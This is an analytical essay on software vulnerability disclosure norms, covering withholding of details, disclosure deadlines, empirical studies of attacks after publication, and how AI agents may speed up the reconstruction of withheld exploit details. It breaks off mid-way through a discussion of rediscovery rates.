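# Disclosure norms when AI can reconstruct withheld technical details

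## What disclosure norms are and why details are withheld

A disclosure norm is a shared expectation about what a person who has found something dangerous should say about it, to whom, and when. A cryptographer who breaks a cipher, a biologist who learns what makes a virus spread more easily and an engineer who finds a hole in a web browser all have information that others could use for harm, and their colleagues expect them to release it carefully. Software security has unusually detailed rules because its practitioners face this choice thousands of times a year and have argued about it in public for decades. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC) has passed reports of flaws between the people who find them and the people who can fix them. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which CERT/CC published in 2017, concedes that many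 of the controversies have no single right answer.

A common compromise in software is to announce a vulnerability but withhold the details others would need to exploit it. The value of this compromise depends on how long outsiders take to work out those details, and AI has shortened that time.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Imagine a free software library that unpacks compressed files and runs on a hundred thousand web servers. On the first of March, a researcher testing it notices that a malformed file makes it crash, and then realises that a carefully built file could make the server run a stranger's commands. The library has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner forbids. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack. The researcher writes a *proof of concept*, a minimal exploit made to confirm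 that the vulnerability is real.

The researcher is the *finder*, and the programmer who looks after the library is its *maintainer* (for a commercial product, the vendor). The companies that run the servers are the *users*. CERT/CC calls them deployers because they have to apply the fix, and it adds a coordinator for when the parties need someone to carry messages between them. The *attacker* is anyone who would use the flaw against the users.

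The finder writes to the maintainer in private. The flaw is now a *zero-day*, a vulnerability with no public *patch* (a change to the software that removes the vulnerability). The two agree on a *disclosure window*, the time the finder gives the maintainer before publishing (90 days is common). They also tell two companies that ship the library in their products, under an *embargo*, an agreement among those told early to stay silent until a set time. The maintainer needs three weeks to confirm the report and write the patch. On 22 March the patch goes out with a short notice and a *CVE record*, a public catalogue entry that gives the vulnerability an identifier and a short description.

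No server is safer until the patch is installed. The flaw is now an *n-day*, a vulnerability that is public or patched but still present on many machines. Some users update the same night, others wait for their monthly maintenance, and a few have forgotten that they run the library. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) described the same range of behaviour and added that cautious organisations are right to test a patch before installing it.

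Meanwhile, an attacker who had never heard of the library reads the notice, downloads the old and new versions and compares them. This is *reconstruction*, which means working out withheld details from what has been published or leaked. In *rediscovery*, a second party finds the same flaw without any hint from the first, which could have happened at any time, including before March.

### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure, permanent secrecy

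The finder in this story practised *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the maintainer privately and publishing after a patch or a deadline. The finder also had two other options.

*Full disclosure* means publishing all details at once, whether or not a patch exists. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, finders who follow this practice typically publish proof-of-concept code with the report, and some give the vendor no notice. Its defenders argue that it lets users see the full impact, protect themselves and demand a fix, and that it lets other researchers reproduce the finding.

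*Permanent secrecy* means the public never learns of the vulnerability. The finder may tell nobody, or the vendor may warn only its own customers. CERT/CC observes that vendors sometimes like secrecy because it protects trade secrets and spares them bad press. Private warnings can work where a vendor knows every customer, but they don't work for something like the archive library, whose maintainer has no list of who runs it. A milder form of secrecy is the silent fix, a patch whose release notes never mention the vulnerability. Users are far less likely to install a fix when nobody has told them what it is for. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), five government agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom advise suppliers against silent fixes and non-disclosure agreements. Hardly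 any data exist on how well secrecy works, because the flaws stay hidden.

Coordinated disclosure sets the order of events but not how much the finder eventually publishes. The finder of the archive flaw could publish everything on 22 March, or publish a paragraph and withhold the proof of concept for a month. CERT/CC calls the second option limited or partial disclosure, and says its purpose is to slow exploit development until a fix is ready and in place.

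### The ladder of detail

Arbaugh and colleagues described a continuum in who learns about a flaw and how much they learn about it. For most purposes, six levels of disclosure are enough, each revealing more than the one before.

1. That a flaw exists. "A serious flaw in the archive library; expect an update on Tuesday." Users can arrange for staff to be at work. Attackers learn that a search of this code will pay.
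2. Where it lies. If the notice names the part of the library that reads one old file format, users who never handle that format can switch it off. An attacker now has perhaps two thousand lines to read instead of two hundred thousand.
3. A description: what sort of programming mistake it is, what an attacker would gain, under what conditions. This is roughly the content of a good CVE record. CISA and its partner agencies ask suppliers to fill in the root cause and a standard severity rating, so official advice already favours climbing this far.
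4. The patch. Users can finally repair their machines. In open-source software the patch also shows which lines changed, and those lines usually point straight at the mistake. With closed products an attacker has to compare the compiled programs, which is more work.
5. A proof of concept. Users can test whether they are exposed and whether the patch holds, and security firms can build alarms. The attacker receives a working start.
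6. A finished exploit, reliable and easy to run. It offers defenders little beyond what the proof of concept gave them, and it removes the need for skill.

Arbaugh and colleagues called the last of these changes "scripting" and considered it the point at which a vulnerability becomes industrialised. Scripting lets people with almost no skill carry out intrusions that previously required moderate skill, so the number of possible attackers grows enormously.

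The fourth step, the patch, is the hardest to withhold. A maintainer can keep a proof of concept private indefinitely with only modest drawbacks, but a patch must be distributed to protect users, and attackers can then learn a good deal from it. So a finder who "withholds the details" after a patch is released is withholding only the top two steps, and sometimes part of the description.

*Windows of Vulnerability* describes a 1998 case in which withheld details became public after only six days. On 10 July, Terry Gray of the University of Washington announced that the university's widely used mail server had a flaw and linked to a fix, but did not say exactly what the problem was. On 16 July, an anonymous message to Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws, supplied the details, and its author released an automated exploit the same day. CERT/CC issued a public warning on 20 July.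 The dates don't show whether the anonymous author worked out the details from the fix or already knew them. Outsiders generally have difficulty telling reconstruction from rediscovery.

### The argument for withholding

The case for holding details back can be put as four premises.

1. No attacker already has the secret.
2. What the finder does publish does not let others work out the rest in useful time.
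3. Defenders use the delay.
4. Silence costs less than it saves.

If all four claims hold, withholding is plainly right. But the claims are separate, and a finder who is right about three can still do harm. Each claim can also be partly true, and how far it holds matters more in practice than whether it is strictly true.

A finder can almost never know that the first premise is literally true. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and prominent advocate of openness, attacked it in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), arguing that attackers have proved quite able to discover secret flaws. In an earlier essay, which the Information Security News mailing list carried, he reported evidence from advocates of openness that attackers had sometimes passed flaws around for months or years before the vendor heard of them. But the argument requires only that few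 attackers have the secret and that those few are not sharing it. A spy agency that keeps the archive flaw for three chosen targets is a smaller danger to a hundred thousand servers than a tool anyone can download, and a careless announcement can add the danger of such a tool to that of the agency.

The second premise depends on what counts as "useful time". A skilled attacker with both versions of the archive library is expected to find the flaw eventually, but people who withhold details hope this will take longer than most users take to update. For many years they relied on a shortage of skilled people, since few programmers could turn a patch into an exploit and most of them had other jobs. An *AI agent*, a language model that uses tools over many steps, for instance to read code, run programs and correct its own errors, eases that shortage. If the agent runs on an *open-weight model*,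 one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, no company can refuse the request.

The third premise covers two delays that are easily confused. The first gives the maintainer time to write a patch, and the second gives users time to install it. A finder may have good grounds for staying silent during one delay but not the other. How fast users move varies greatly by product. CERT/CC notes that online services and app stores can often reach most customers quickly, whereas a device with embedded software may need new firmware or physical replacement, and may never get either. In some cases, it is unclear who would use the time. When researchers showed that a whole family of machine-learning classifiers could be fooled, CERT/CC had to ask whom to notify, since the inventors of the training method had deployed nothing and the developers who had deployed classifiers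 were impossible to list.

CISA and its partners warn in their guidance that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently, and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. Each company added to an embargo gets a head start on defending against the flaw, but it could also leak the details.

Defenders of secrecy tend to overlook the last of the four premises, that withholding details also does harm, some of it to the people secrecy should protect. A user who reads only that an update "fixes a security issue" cannot tell whether to install it immediately or wait until the end of the month. Other researchers cannot check the claim or look for the same mistake elsewhere. The maintainer may also leave the flaw unfixed. Schneier writes that before full disclosure became normal, companies ignored private reports, and when researchers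 then announced flaws without details, companies called the flaws "theoretical" and kept ignoring them. He attributes this to economic incentives. A vulnerability hurts users much more than the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public-relations problem and fixes it when the publicity becomes bad enough. On this view, coordinated disclosure is a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

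That argument supports a credible deadline more than immediate publication, and Schneier more or less concedes this when he calls the private head start a good idea. A finder gives up much less leverage by withholding the proof of concept after a patch exists than by withholding everything before then, because the vendor has already released the fix the finder wanted.

### Three accounts of when secrecy helps

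The oldest idea in this debate comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, the second of which was that the system must not depend on secrecy and that an enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that a cipher's security must rest on the choice of key alone and the designer should treat everything else as public. *Security by Obscurity*, a post on Princeton University's CITP Blog, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than methods. People can use different keys in different places, so that one loss stays local, and they can calculate how hard a random key is to guess. The details of a vulnerability fail both tests, because they are identical on every affected server and nobody can say beforehand how long a stranger will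 need to work them out. Kerckhoffs's principle does not create a duty to publish, however. Petitcolas points out that the method need only be *considered* public while the system is being designed. The Princeton post offers a better comparison for someone who finds a vulnerability, which is a troopship crossing an ocean. The navy cannot encrypt the ship, so it hides the route, which has to stay secret only until the ship arrives.

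Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the White House, developed a model to explain why computer experts say that there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". The Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the model, which sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Publishing, as open-source developers do, is right when disclosure helps defenders and hardly helps attackers. Secrecy, as the military practises it, is right when disclosure mostly helps attackers. If disclosure does little for either, the information is effectively public already, and if it does a lot for both, the parties have to share it with some people and not others. Swire argues that openness so often suits computers because attackers can try repeatedly.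 *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) compares software to a pit covered with leaves, which catches the first trespasser but not the friends that the trespasser warns. Dave Aitel, a security professional who debated the model with Swire on a mailing list in 2004, added that an attacker can run a program any number of times and needs only one copy. Swire replied that this doesn't hold for software running on somebody else's machine. Both were right about the software they had in mind, and Aitel's argument is the one that applies to the archive library.

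The details of an unpatched or half-patched vulnerability usually fall in Swire's hardest case, because a proof of concept greatly helps both attackers and defenders. Swire's model rates each effect as high or low but, as the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) noted, attaches no numbers to them, so it doesn't help a finder choose a disclosure date when both are high.

The broadest of the three accounts is philosophical. An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues dozens of kinds, and three closely fit the ladder of detail. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a finished exploit. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a prepared person can develop alone, such as a good description of a flaw. An attention hazard arises when someone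 points to what is worth looking at, and even the barest announcement, on the bottom step, does this. Bostrom adds that showing something is possible can prompt others to repeat it, and that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. Still, Bostrom writes that in many instances the best response to an information hazard is no response, because ignorance has its own dangers and policies that restrict information have historically often served special interests.

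### How much a delay saves

A small calculation can show what determines whether two weeks of silence about the archive flaw are worthwhile, a question that neither Kerckhoffs nor Bostrom answers. Schneier suggested plotting the danger from a vulnerability over time and treating the area under the curve as the "window of exposure", which every party to the dispute wants to minimize. The simplest such curve shows the number of machines that are still unpatched.

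Suppose that the patch comes out on day 0 and that the share of machines still unpatched after *t* days is exp(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean patching time. With *m* = 30, about 63 percent of machines are still open after two weeks and 37 percent after thirty days. Suppose also that attackers can do nothing until day *d*, when they have a working exploit, and that from then on every unpatched machine is exposed. The exposure per machine is the area under the curve from day *d* onwards, which comes to *m* × exp(−*d*/*m*). If attackers could act at once it would be *m*. The delay therefore saves

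*m* × (1 − exp(−*d*/*m*)) days of exposure per machine.

If users take a month on average to patch, delaying attackers by 14 days prevents about 11.2 of the 30 days of exposure, and delaying them by one day prevents about 1.0. If users patch in two days on average, a one-day delay prevents about 0.8 of the 2.0 days of exposure.

| Mean patching time | Exposure if attackers act at once | Saved by a 1-day delay | Saved by a 14-day delay |
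|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2.0 days | 0.8 days | 2.0 days |
| 30 days | 30.0 days | 1.0 day | 11.2 days |
| No patch exists | No limit | 1.0 day | 14.0 days |

The fraction of exposure that a delay removes depends only on the ratio of *d* to *m*. A one-day delay removes 39 percent for the two-day patchers, and a fortnight removes 37 percent for the monthly ones. If reconstruction gets faster, withholding loses its value first for users who patch slowly, while users who speed up in step with the attackers keep most of the benefit. Each day of delay protects only the machines still unpatched that day, so the fourteenth day prevents less exposure than the first.

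The bottom row differs because there is no patch, so the curve never falls and the saving is just a 14-day delay in the harm. That delay reduces the total harm only if somebody uses it to build a defence.

The model omits several factors, some of which favour withholding details and some of which do not. It starts when the patch is released, so it excludes earlier zero-day attacks. It also assumes that no attacker already has the withheld details. If there were a one-in-four chance that attackers in general had them, the expected saving would drop from 11.2 days to 8.4. All attackers in the model start on the same day, but in practice a few skilled ones start early and most follow after someone has automated the exploit. Withholding a proof of concept may delay the larger group for weeks but the skilled attackers hardly at all. The model also treats a machine as safe once it is patched, although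 an intruder who got in beforehand may still be there.

The smooth curve also overstates how quickly the slowest users patch. Arbaugh and colleagues traced reported break-ins through a flaw in *phf*, a small program that came with two popular web servers. The finder posted the details in February 1996, and instructions for correcting the flaw followed within weeks. An automated exploit appeared in June. Reported intrusions rose sharply only in August and continued until November 1998. The reports were voluntary and so understate the total, but their timing is evidence against the theory that a short delay provides most of the benefit. The great majority of those break-ins came months after the details and the fix were public, so withholding the details for two weeks would not have prevented them.

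The calculation's most serious omission is that it treats *m*, the mean patching time, as fixed whatever the finder publishes. Vague notices may make users slower to patch. Suppose that with full details, users patch in 30 days on average and attackers are active from the first day, while a vague notice delays attackers by 14 days but leaves users less worried. If the vague notice raises the mean patching time to 42 days, exposure is again 30 days per machine, so withholding the details has not reduced it. If the notice delays attackers by only one day, raising the mean from 30 to 31 days is enough to cancel the benefit.

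## What disclosure practice showed before AI

What a finder publishes about a vulnerability affects how fast vendors write patches and how fast users install them. Most disputes over disclosure have been about the size of these effects, and for a long time the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Economists and security researchers began measuring these effects in the early 2000s.

### From private reports to deadlines

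In the early 1990s, someone who found a flaw was expected to report it privately to the vendor or to CERT/CC and wait. CERT/CC published an advisory once the vendor had a fix, but nothing obliged the vendor to write one. Schneier's complaint that companies failed to act on private reports goes back to this period. Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 as a remedy. Subscribers posted full details of flaws, often with working code, and vendors learned of them at the same time as their customers and attackers.

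Vendors, in turn, complained that finders published without warning them. In June 2000 the hacker rain forest puppy responded with *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, a message to Bugtraq. Vendors kept replying "we were never given a chance" or citing an unwritten standard for how many days' notice they should get, so rain forest puppy wrote down a standard and promised to follow it, without asking anyone else to. Version 2.0 came out that October, and rain forest puppy described it as less strict about time and stricter about communication. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* gave a vendor five days to answer a report and then required it to stay in touch at least every five days. A vendor could take longer over the patch if it kept communicating, but could expect the finder to publish if it stopped. The policy let the finder decide whether to include an exploit when publishing.

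CERT/CC changed its policy in the same month. From 9 October, CERT/CC (2000) would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It allowed exceptions for flaws that attackers were already using, for especially serious or trivial threats, and for fixes that required changing an established standard. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits. In ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000), Shawn Hernan, who led the centre's vulnerability handling, said that the industry "is moving away from polar extremes". On the ladder of detail, CERT/CC would now withhold the lower steps only for a limited time, and it would not publish the top two at all. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses the 45-day period.

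### Culp and "information anarchy"

Neither policy settled whether finders in general should publish exploits after the waiting period ended. In 2001 a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, made that question urgent. Russ Cooper, who moderated a mailing list about Windows flaws, told Fisher for *Policing the Virus Defenders* (2001) that irresponsible full disclosure could lead to something worse than the recent Code Red worm. He wanted a Responsible Disclosure Forum to assess each new flaw before its details became public.

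Two months later Culp (2001), the head of Microsoft's Security Response Center, made the case more bluntly in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Culp listed five worms (Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda) and wrote that "we in the security community" had given their criminal authors the help they needed. Culp used "information anarchy" to mean deliberately publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw, with no regard for how readers would use them. All five worms used flaws for which such instructions were widely available. Culp added that administrators can apply a patch without knowing how the flaw works, much as people take aspirin without knowing what causes headaches. Culp also argued that if publishing exploits was meant to frighten users into patching, the worms had shown that it didn't work.

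The Register's *MS says stop discussing hack exploits* (2001) brought the essay to a wider audience, and the replies were hostile. eWeek's editorial *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes and mocked the idea that a patch would appear if security firms just quietly told Microsoft about a problem. Schneier again pointed to vendors' record of ignoring private reports.

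The two sides were partly talking about different delays, one in vendors releasing patches and the other in users installing them. Microsoft had released a patch for the Code Red flaw about a month before the worm appeared, but many users had not installed it. Publicity can shame a vendor into releasing a patch, but it had done much less to get the owners of several hundred thousand web servers to install one. Culp's evidence about the worm writers was weaker, because their use of published instructions doesn't show that they would have failed without them. To show that, he would have needed to compare the number of attacks on similar flaws with and without published instructions, and nobody in 2001 had those counts.

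Disclosure practice still moved somewhat towards Culp's position. SecurityFocus, which by then ran Bugtraq, stopped listing exploit code in January 2003. People who disliked the shift had already started a rival mailing list, Full-Disclosure, in July 2002.

### Project Zero's ninety days

When a deadline is negotiated, the vendor can keep asking for more time. In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own, and gave every vendor the same 90-day deadline. If the vendor missed it, the team published the whole report on its bug tracker, usually with a proof of concept. Google already had a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers were using.

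The rule soon caused a public dispute. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A month later Project Zero added a grace period to the rule. The later revisions instead address what happens to the details when a vendor patches on time.

| Policy from | Time for the vendor to patch | When details appear if the vendor patches in time |
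|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 90 days | Once the patch is available |
| 2015 | 90 days, plus up to 14 if a patch is nearly ready | Once the patch is available |
| 2020 | As in 2015 | On day 90 |
| 2021 | As in 2015 | 30 days after the patch |

Until 2020, if a vendor patched a flaw on day 20, the details were published around day 20, before most users had installed the patch. Waiting until day 90 stopped penalizing vendors for patching quickly and gave them a reason to repair flaws thoroughly. But users' time to install a patch now depended on how long the vendor took, so a patch on day 89 left them one day. The 2021 version set separate periods for patching and for installing the patch. It clearly relies on the second premise of the argument for withholding, since it helps only if attackers need a good part of the month to work out the flaw from the patch.

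Other security firms set different terms. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), the Swiss firm modzero also allowed 90 days, but published sooner if the vendor released a fix, and immediately if the vendor ignored repeated messages for 14 days. Rapid7 (2022) told CERT/CC after 15 days and published after 60, with reasonable extensions.

Hardly anyone derived these figures from data. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choice as a game in which a planner who cares about everyone's losses sets the deadline, and a vendor who cares about its own decides how fast to patch. It concludes that neither secrecy nor instant publication is best, and that the planner can shorten the window to hurry the vendor. The best length in such a model depends on how quickly attacks follow disclosure and how strongly vendors respond to pressure,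 both of which have to be measured.

### Whether publication speeds the patch

People in these disputes tend to conflate the claim that the threat of publication makes vendors patch sooner with the claim that publishing details brings more attacks. Both may be true, but the evidence for each comes from different studies with different weaknesses.

The usual evidence for the claim about vendors comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006). Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, they estimated that disclosure made a vendor 137 percent more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched faster when the flaw was severe or CERT/CC was handling the case, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source ones. A revised version appeared in 2010 as *An Empirical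 Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*.

Severity could distort this comparison, because finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed the data. In its unadjusted plot of flaws from 2001 to 2003, public flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones, the reverse of what Arora and colleagues reported. The post attributes this to finders reporting dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixing dangerous flaws first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concludes that privately reported flaws took 35 percent longer to patch, or 63 percent longer in a revised model.

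The post misinterprets the direction of the effect in its model. The model is a Cox regression, which estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient means a quicker patch. Severity and open source also have positive coefficients in the same output, and Arora and colleagues found that vendors fixed severe and open-source flaws faster. The 35 percent is therefore an increase in the patching rate for private reports, averaged over three very different years. For a flaw of average severity, the coefficients imply that vendors patched private reports at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. The model fits badly and differs from the one Arora and colleagues used, so it doesn't refute them. But the effect changes sign from one year to the next, which makes it less solid than a reader might infer from the figure of 137 percent.

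Even after adjusting for severity, the comparison could not measure the effect of threatening to publish, because that would require vendors who faced no such threat. CERT/CC was already publishing reports after 45 days throughout 2001 to 2003, so many of the "private" reports came with a deadline. Comparing them with flaws that finders published at once measures only what immediate publication adds to the threat.

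Project Zero's record bears on the threat more directly. When the team started, some vendors took more than six months to fix a flaw. Google reported that by the start of 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7 percent of the team's reported flaws within the deadline. There was no control group, and large vendors were hiring more security staff in those years anyway. Still, the change is large, and vendors have a clear motive to meet the deadline. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) cites research showing that software companies lose market value when someone discloses a flaw in their products. A credible deadline probably speeds repair, but nothing in this evidence suggests that the finder must also publish an exploit to get that effect.

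### Attacks on published and secret flaws

In the same paper, Arora and colleagues made one of the first systematic attempts to count attacks before and after disclosure. Earlier counts relied on voluntary reports, but they used honeypots, which are internet-connected computers with no legitimate use, so any traffic to them is suspect. They recorded the traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. They then matched it against public signatures, which are rules that link a pattern of traffic to the flaw it targets, and counted attempts against each of 328 flaws drawn at random from a public database. In each period, a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws.

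Their simplest estimate is that publishing a flaw adds 0.74 attacks per computer per day. They calculated it by taking the change in attacks on published flaws from one period to the next and subtracting the change for flaws that were still secret. But they made a sign error. Average attacks on published but unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, and they entered this fall of 1.96 as a rise. Correcting the sign reduces the average effect of publishing to about 0.25. Nearly all of that comes from a burst of attacks on secret flaws in the first period that had subsided by the second. The companion estimate, that patching a known flaw prevents 0.48 attacks a day, falls to roughly zero.

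Serious flaws in popular software draw both publicity and attacks, so a comparison between flaws can make publicity look like the cause of the attacks. In the same paper, Arora and colleagues reduce this problem with a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything about the flaw that stays fixed, including how serious it is. They estimate that publication adds about 0.11 attacks per computer per day and that the release of a patch adds another 0.17. The direction is plausible, but they give no margin of error for the 0.11, and the method can't rule out that a rise in attacks sometimes prompts publication.

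When Arora and colleagues allowed for the time since each event, they found that patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, while patching a previously unknown flaw produced a spike that then faded. The first attack came on average 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days after if a patch came with the announcement. They took this as a sign that patches give attackers information. That is likely, though the two averages are unadjusted, and flaws announced with a patch may simply be in more popular products.

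Even a perfect count of attempts would not measure the harm from disclosure. Attempts against patched machines fail, and honeypots attract crude mass attacks more than careful attacks on a particular organisation.

### What happened to zero-days after disclosure

Honeypots are especially poor at catching zero-day attacks, which are rare and usually selective. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for these attacks in records from real computers. The antivirus company Symantec had logged the programs that consenting customers downloaded on 11 million machines from February 2008 onwards. Bilge and Dumitras identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched the log for copies downloaded before those flaws became public. Any such copy was evidence of a zero-day attack.

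They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days on average. The records began in February 2008, so the true durations may be longer. A flaw is therefore not necessarily secret just because no one has announced it. But attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines, which fits the weaker form of the first premise, that a few attackers know the secret and don't share it.

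Bilge and Dumitras found that the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 after disclosure. Several things inflate the upper figure or have little to do with published details, though people often quote it as the harm done by publication. The study counted downloads before disclosure but antivirus detections after it. The earlier count could include only files identical to ones that Symantec later identified, so it missed attacks in which the file was altered for each target. Selection may also explain some of the growth, because all 18 flaws had already proved worth attacking. A growing attack is also more likely to be discovered, so in some cases the growth may have caused the disclosure.

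Bilge and Dumitras thought the increase most likely came from criminals putting existing, field-tested exploits into new malware. An attacker who already has an exploit doesn't need the finder's description, but the announcement gives them a reason to hurry, because the exploit will soon be worth much less. Bilge and Dumitras recount that the exploit used against the security company RSA in 2011 went to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently because its owners wanted to use it while they could. A notice with no technical content would set off the same rush, and so would a patch.

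The study provides good evidence that attacks multiply around the time of disclosure, but little evidence of how many a finder could prevent by withholding technical details.

### Public exploit code

Isolating the effect of details requires comparing flaws that all became public but with different amounts of information. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, came closest to doing this. They compared flaws that finders had released through full disclosure with flaws that had gone through limited disclosure, where vendors and security firms hear first. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for known attacks, at 960 firms.

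Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. The total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explain that attacks on fully disclosed flaws both start and end sooner. They infer that defenders put countermeasures in place faster and attackers then move on. They decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. The harmful effect of full disclosure was larger when many other flaws were coming out, which suggests that attackers take advantage of overworked defenders.

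The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, because more machines are still unpatched, unless patching also moves earlier by as much. The alerts don't show whether it did. They are also biased, because a detection system raises an alert only after somebody has written a rule for the attack, and full details make that rule easier to write. Some attacks that seem to have happened earlier may only have been detected earlier. Finders may also have chosen full disclosure for flaws that were already easier to exploit.

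Full disclosure often includes an exploit but doesn't have to. Kenna Security, a company that helps customers decide which flaws to patch first, worked with the Cyentia Institute to study exploits specifically, asking whether publishing them encourages repair, improves defence or speeds up break-ins. The study covered 12 million machines and other assets at almost 500 organisations, with 6 billion vulnerabilities among them, according to SoS-VO's *Publishing Exploits Early Doesn't Encourage Patching or Help Defense, Data Shows*. SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows* summarised the findings as showing that exploits published before a patch bring a good deal of danger and little benefit.

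Confounding is a serious worry with exploit code because people write it for flaws that matter. A flaw in a widely used firewall will attract a public exploit, but it would attract attackers without one. Even six billion observations don't remove this problem if the flaws with exploits differ from the flaws without. The timing of attacks helps a little in judging whether attackers used the published code. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes honeypot research in which attacks on a Fortinet network product began within six days of a public proof of concept. A gap that short suggests copying, though attackers working from the patch might have finished in the same week.

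Together, the studies make it likely that publishing technical details leads to earlier attacks, and that publishing a ready-made exploit before the patch does more harm than good. They do not provide a reliable estimate of how many additional attacks the details cause.

### Results that relied on slow, skilled work

In all of these studies the attackers were people, and they needed time to turn a flaw into a reliable exploit. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study of a private collection of real exploits, found that developers took a median of 22 days to produce an exploit after finding the flaw. Attackers working from a public description could be faster. Bilge and Dumitras looked at flaws that attackers had used in malicious files, and for 42 percent of them, exploits were in circulation within 30 days of disclosure. They also cite work from 2008 in which researchers generated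 exploits automatically from patches. A delay of weeks was therefore not guaranteed, but it was common enough for disclosure policies to rely on it.

The results about vendors depend least on how quickly attackers can write exploits. Companies hurry to release patches because they fear bad publicity and angry customers, and faster attackers would not reduce that fear. Much of the surge in attacks after zero-day disclosures also came from exploits that already existed, so the speed of writing new ones had little effect on it.

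The 16 days between a patch and the first attack consist largely of the time attackers needed to study the patch, write a working exploit and get round to using it. Project Zero's 30 days of silence are useful only while most attackers still need that time. The ban on publishing exploits relies on a shortage of skilled attackers. If unskilled attackers can get AI to write an exploit, withholding one reduces the danger less.

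In Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison, limited disclosure slowed attacks because attackers lacked the details, while full disclosure seems to have sped up defence by giving defenders those details. If attackers can quickly reconstruct what a finder leaves out, limited disclosure would no longer slow them down. Defenders would still be working from a vague notice unless they also reconstructed the details.

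## How likely it is that someone else finds the same flaw

The first premise of the argument for withholding is that no attacker already has the secret. Finders can't see what attackers know, so researchers estimate how often two parties find the same flaw independently. One method is to take a vendor's bug reports, count the flaws that at least two unconnected parties reported, and divide by the total number of flaws reported. If one of ten reported flaws has duplicates, the rediscovery rate is 10 percent, however many duplicates it has. The other method is to take a private stock of exploits and check how many of the underlying flaws became public through someone else's work within a period such as a year.

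Both methods miss some rediscoveries. Duplicate reports stop once a patch is out, because nobody earns credit for reporting a flaw that is already public, so bug reports cover only the weeks or months before the patch. Studies of a private stock of flaws can detect another finder only if the flaw becomes public. Two spy agencies could hold the same exploit for a decade without the overlap being counted in the rate.

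### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper that circulated in 2004 and appeared in a journal in 2005, argued that if rediscovery is rare, finding and publishing flaws may do more harm than good. Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. Publishing it, even with a patch, sets off a wave of attacks on people who patch slowly. Call the cost of that wave *W*. If the researcher stays silent and nobody else ever finds the flaw, the cost is zero. If an attacker finds it, users suffer a period of secret attacks, costing *S*, and then the public wave as well once somebody notices. Publishing therefore reduces the expected cost only if

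*p* × (*S* + *W*) > *W*,

where *p* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. Rescorla thought *S* was usually much smaller than *W*, because few attackers share the secret and heavy use gives it away. If *S* is a quarter of *W*, *p* has to exceed 80 percent.

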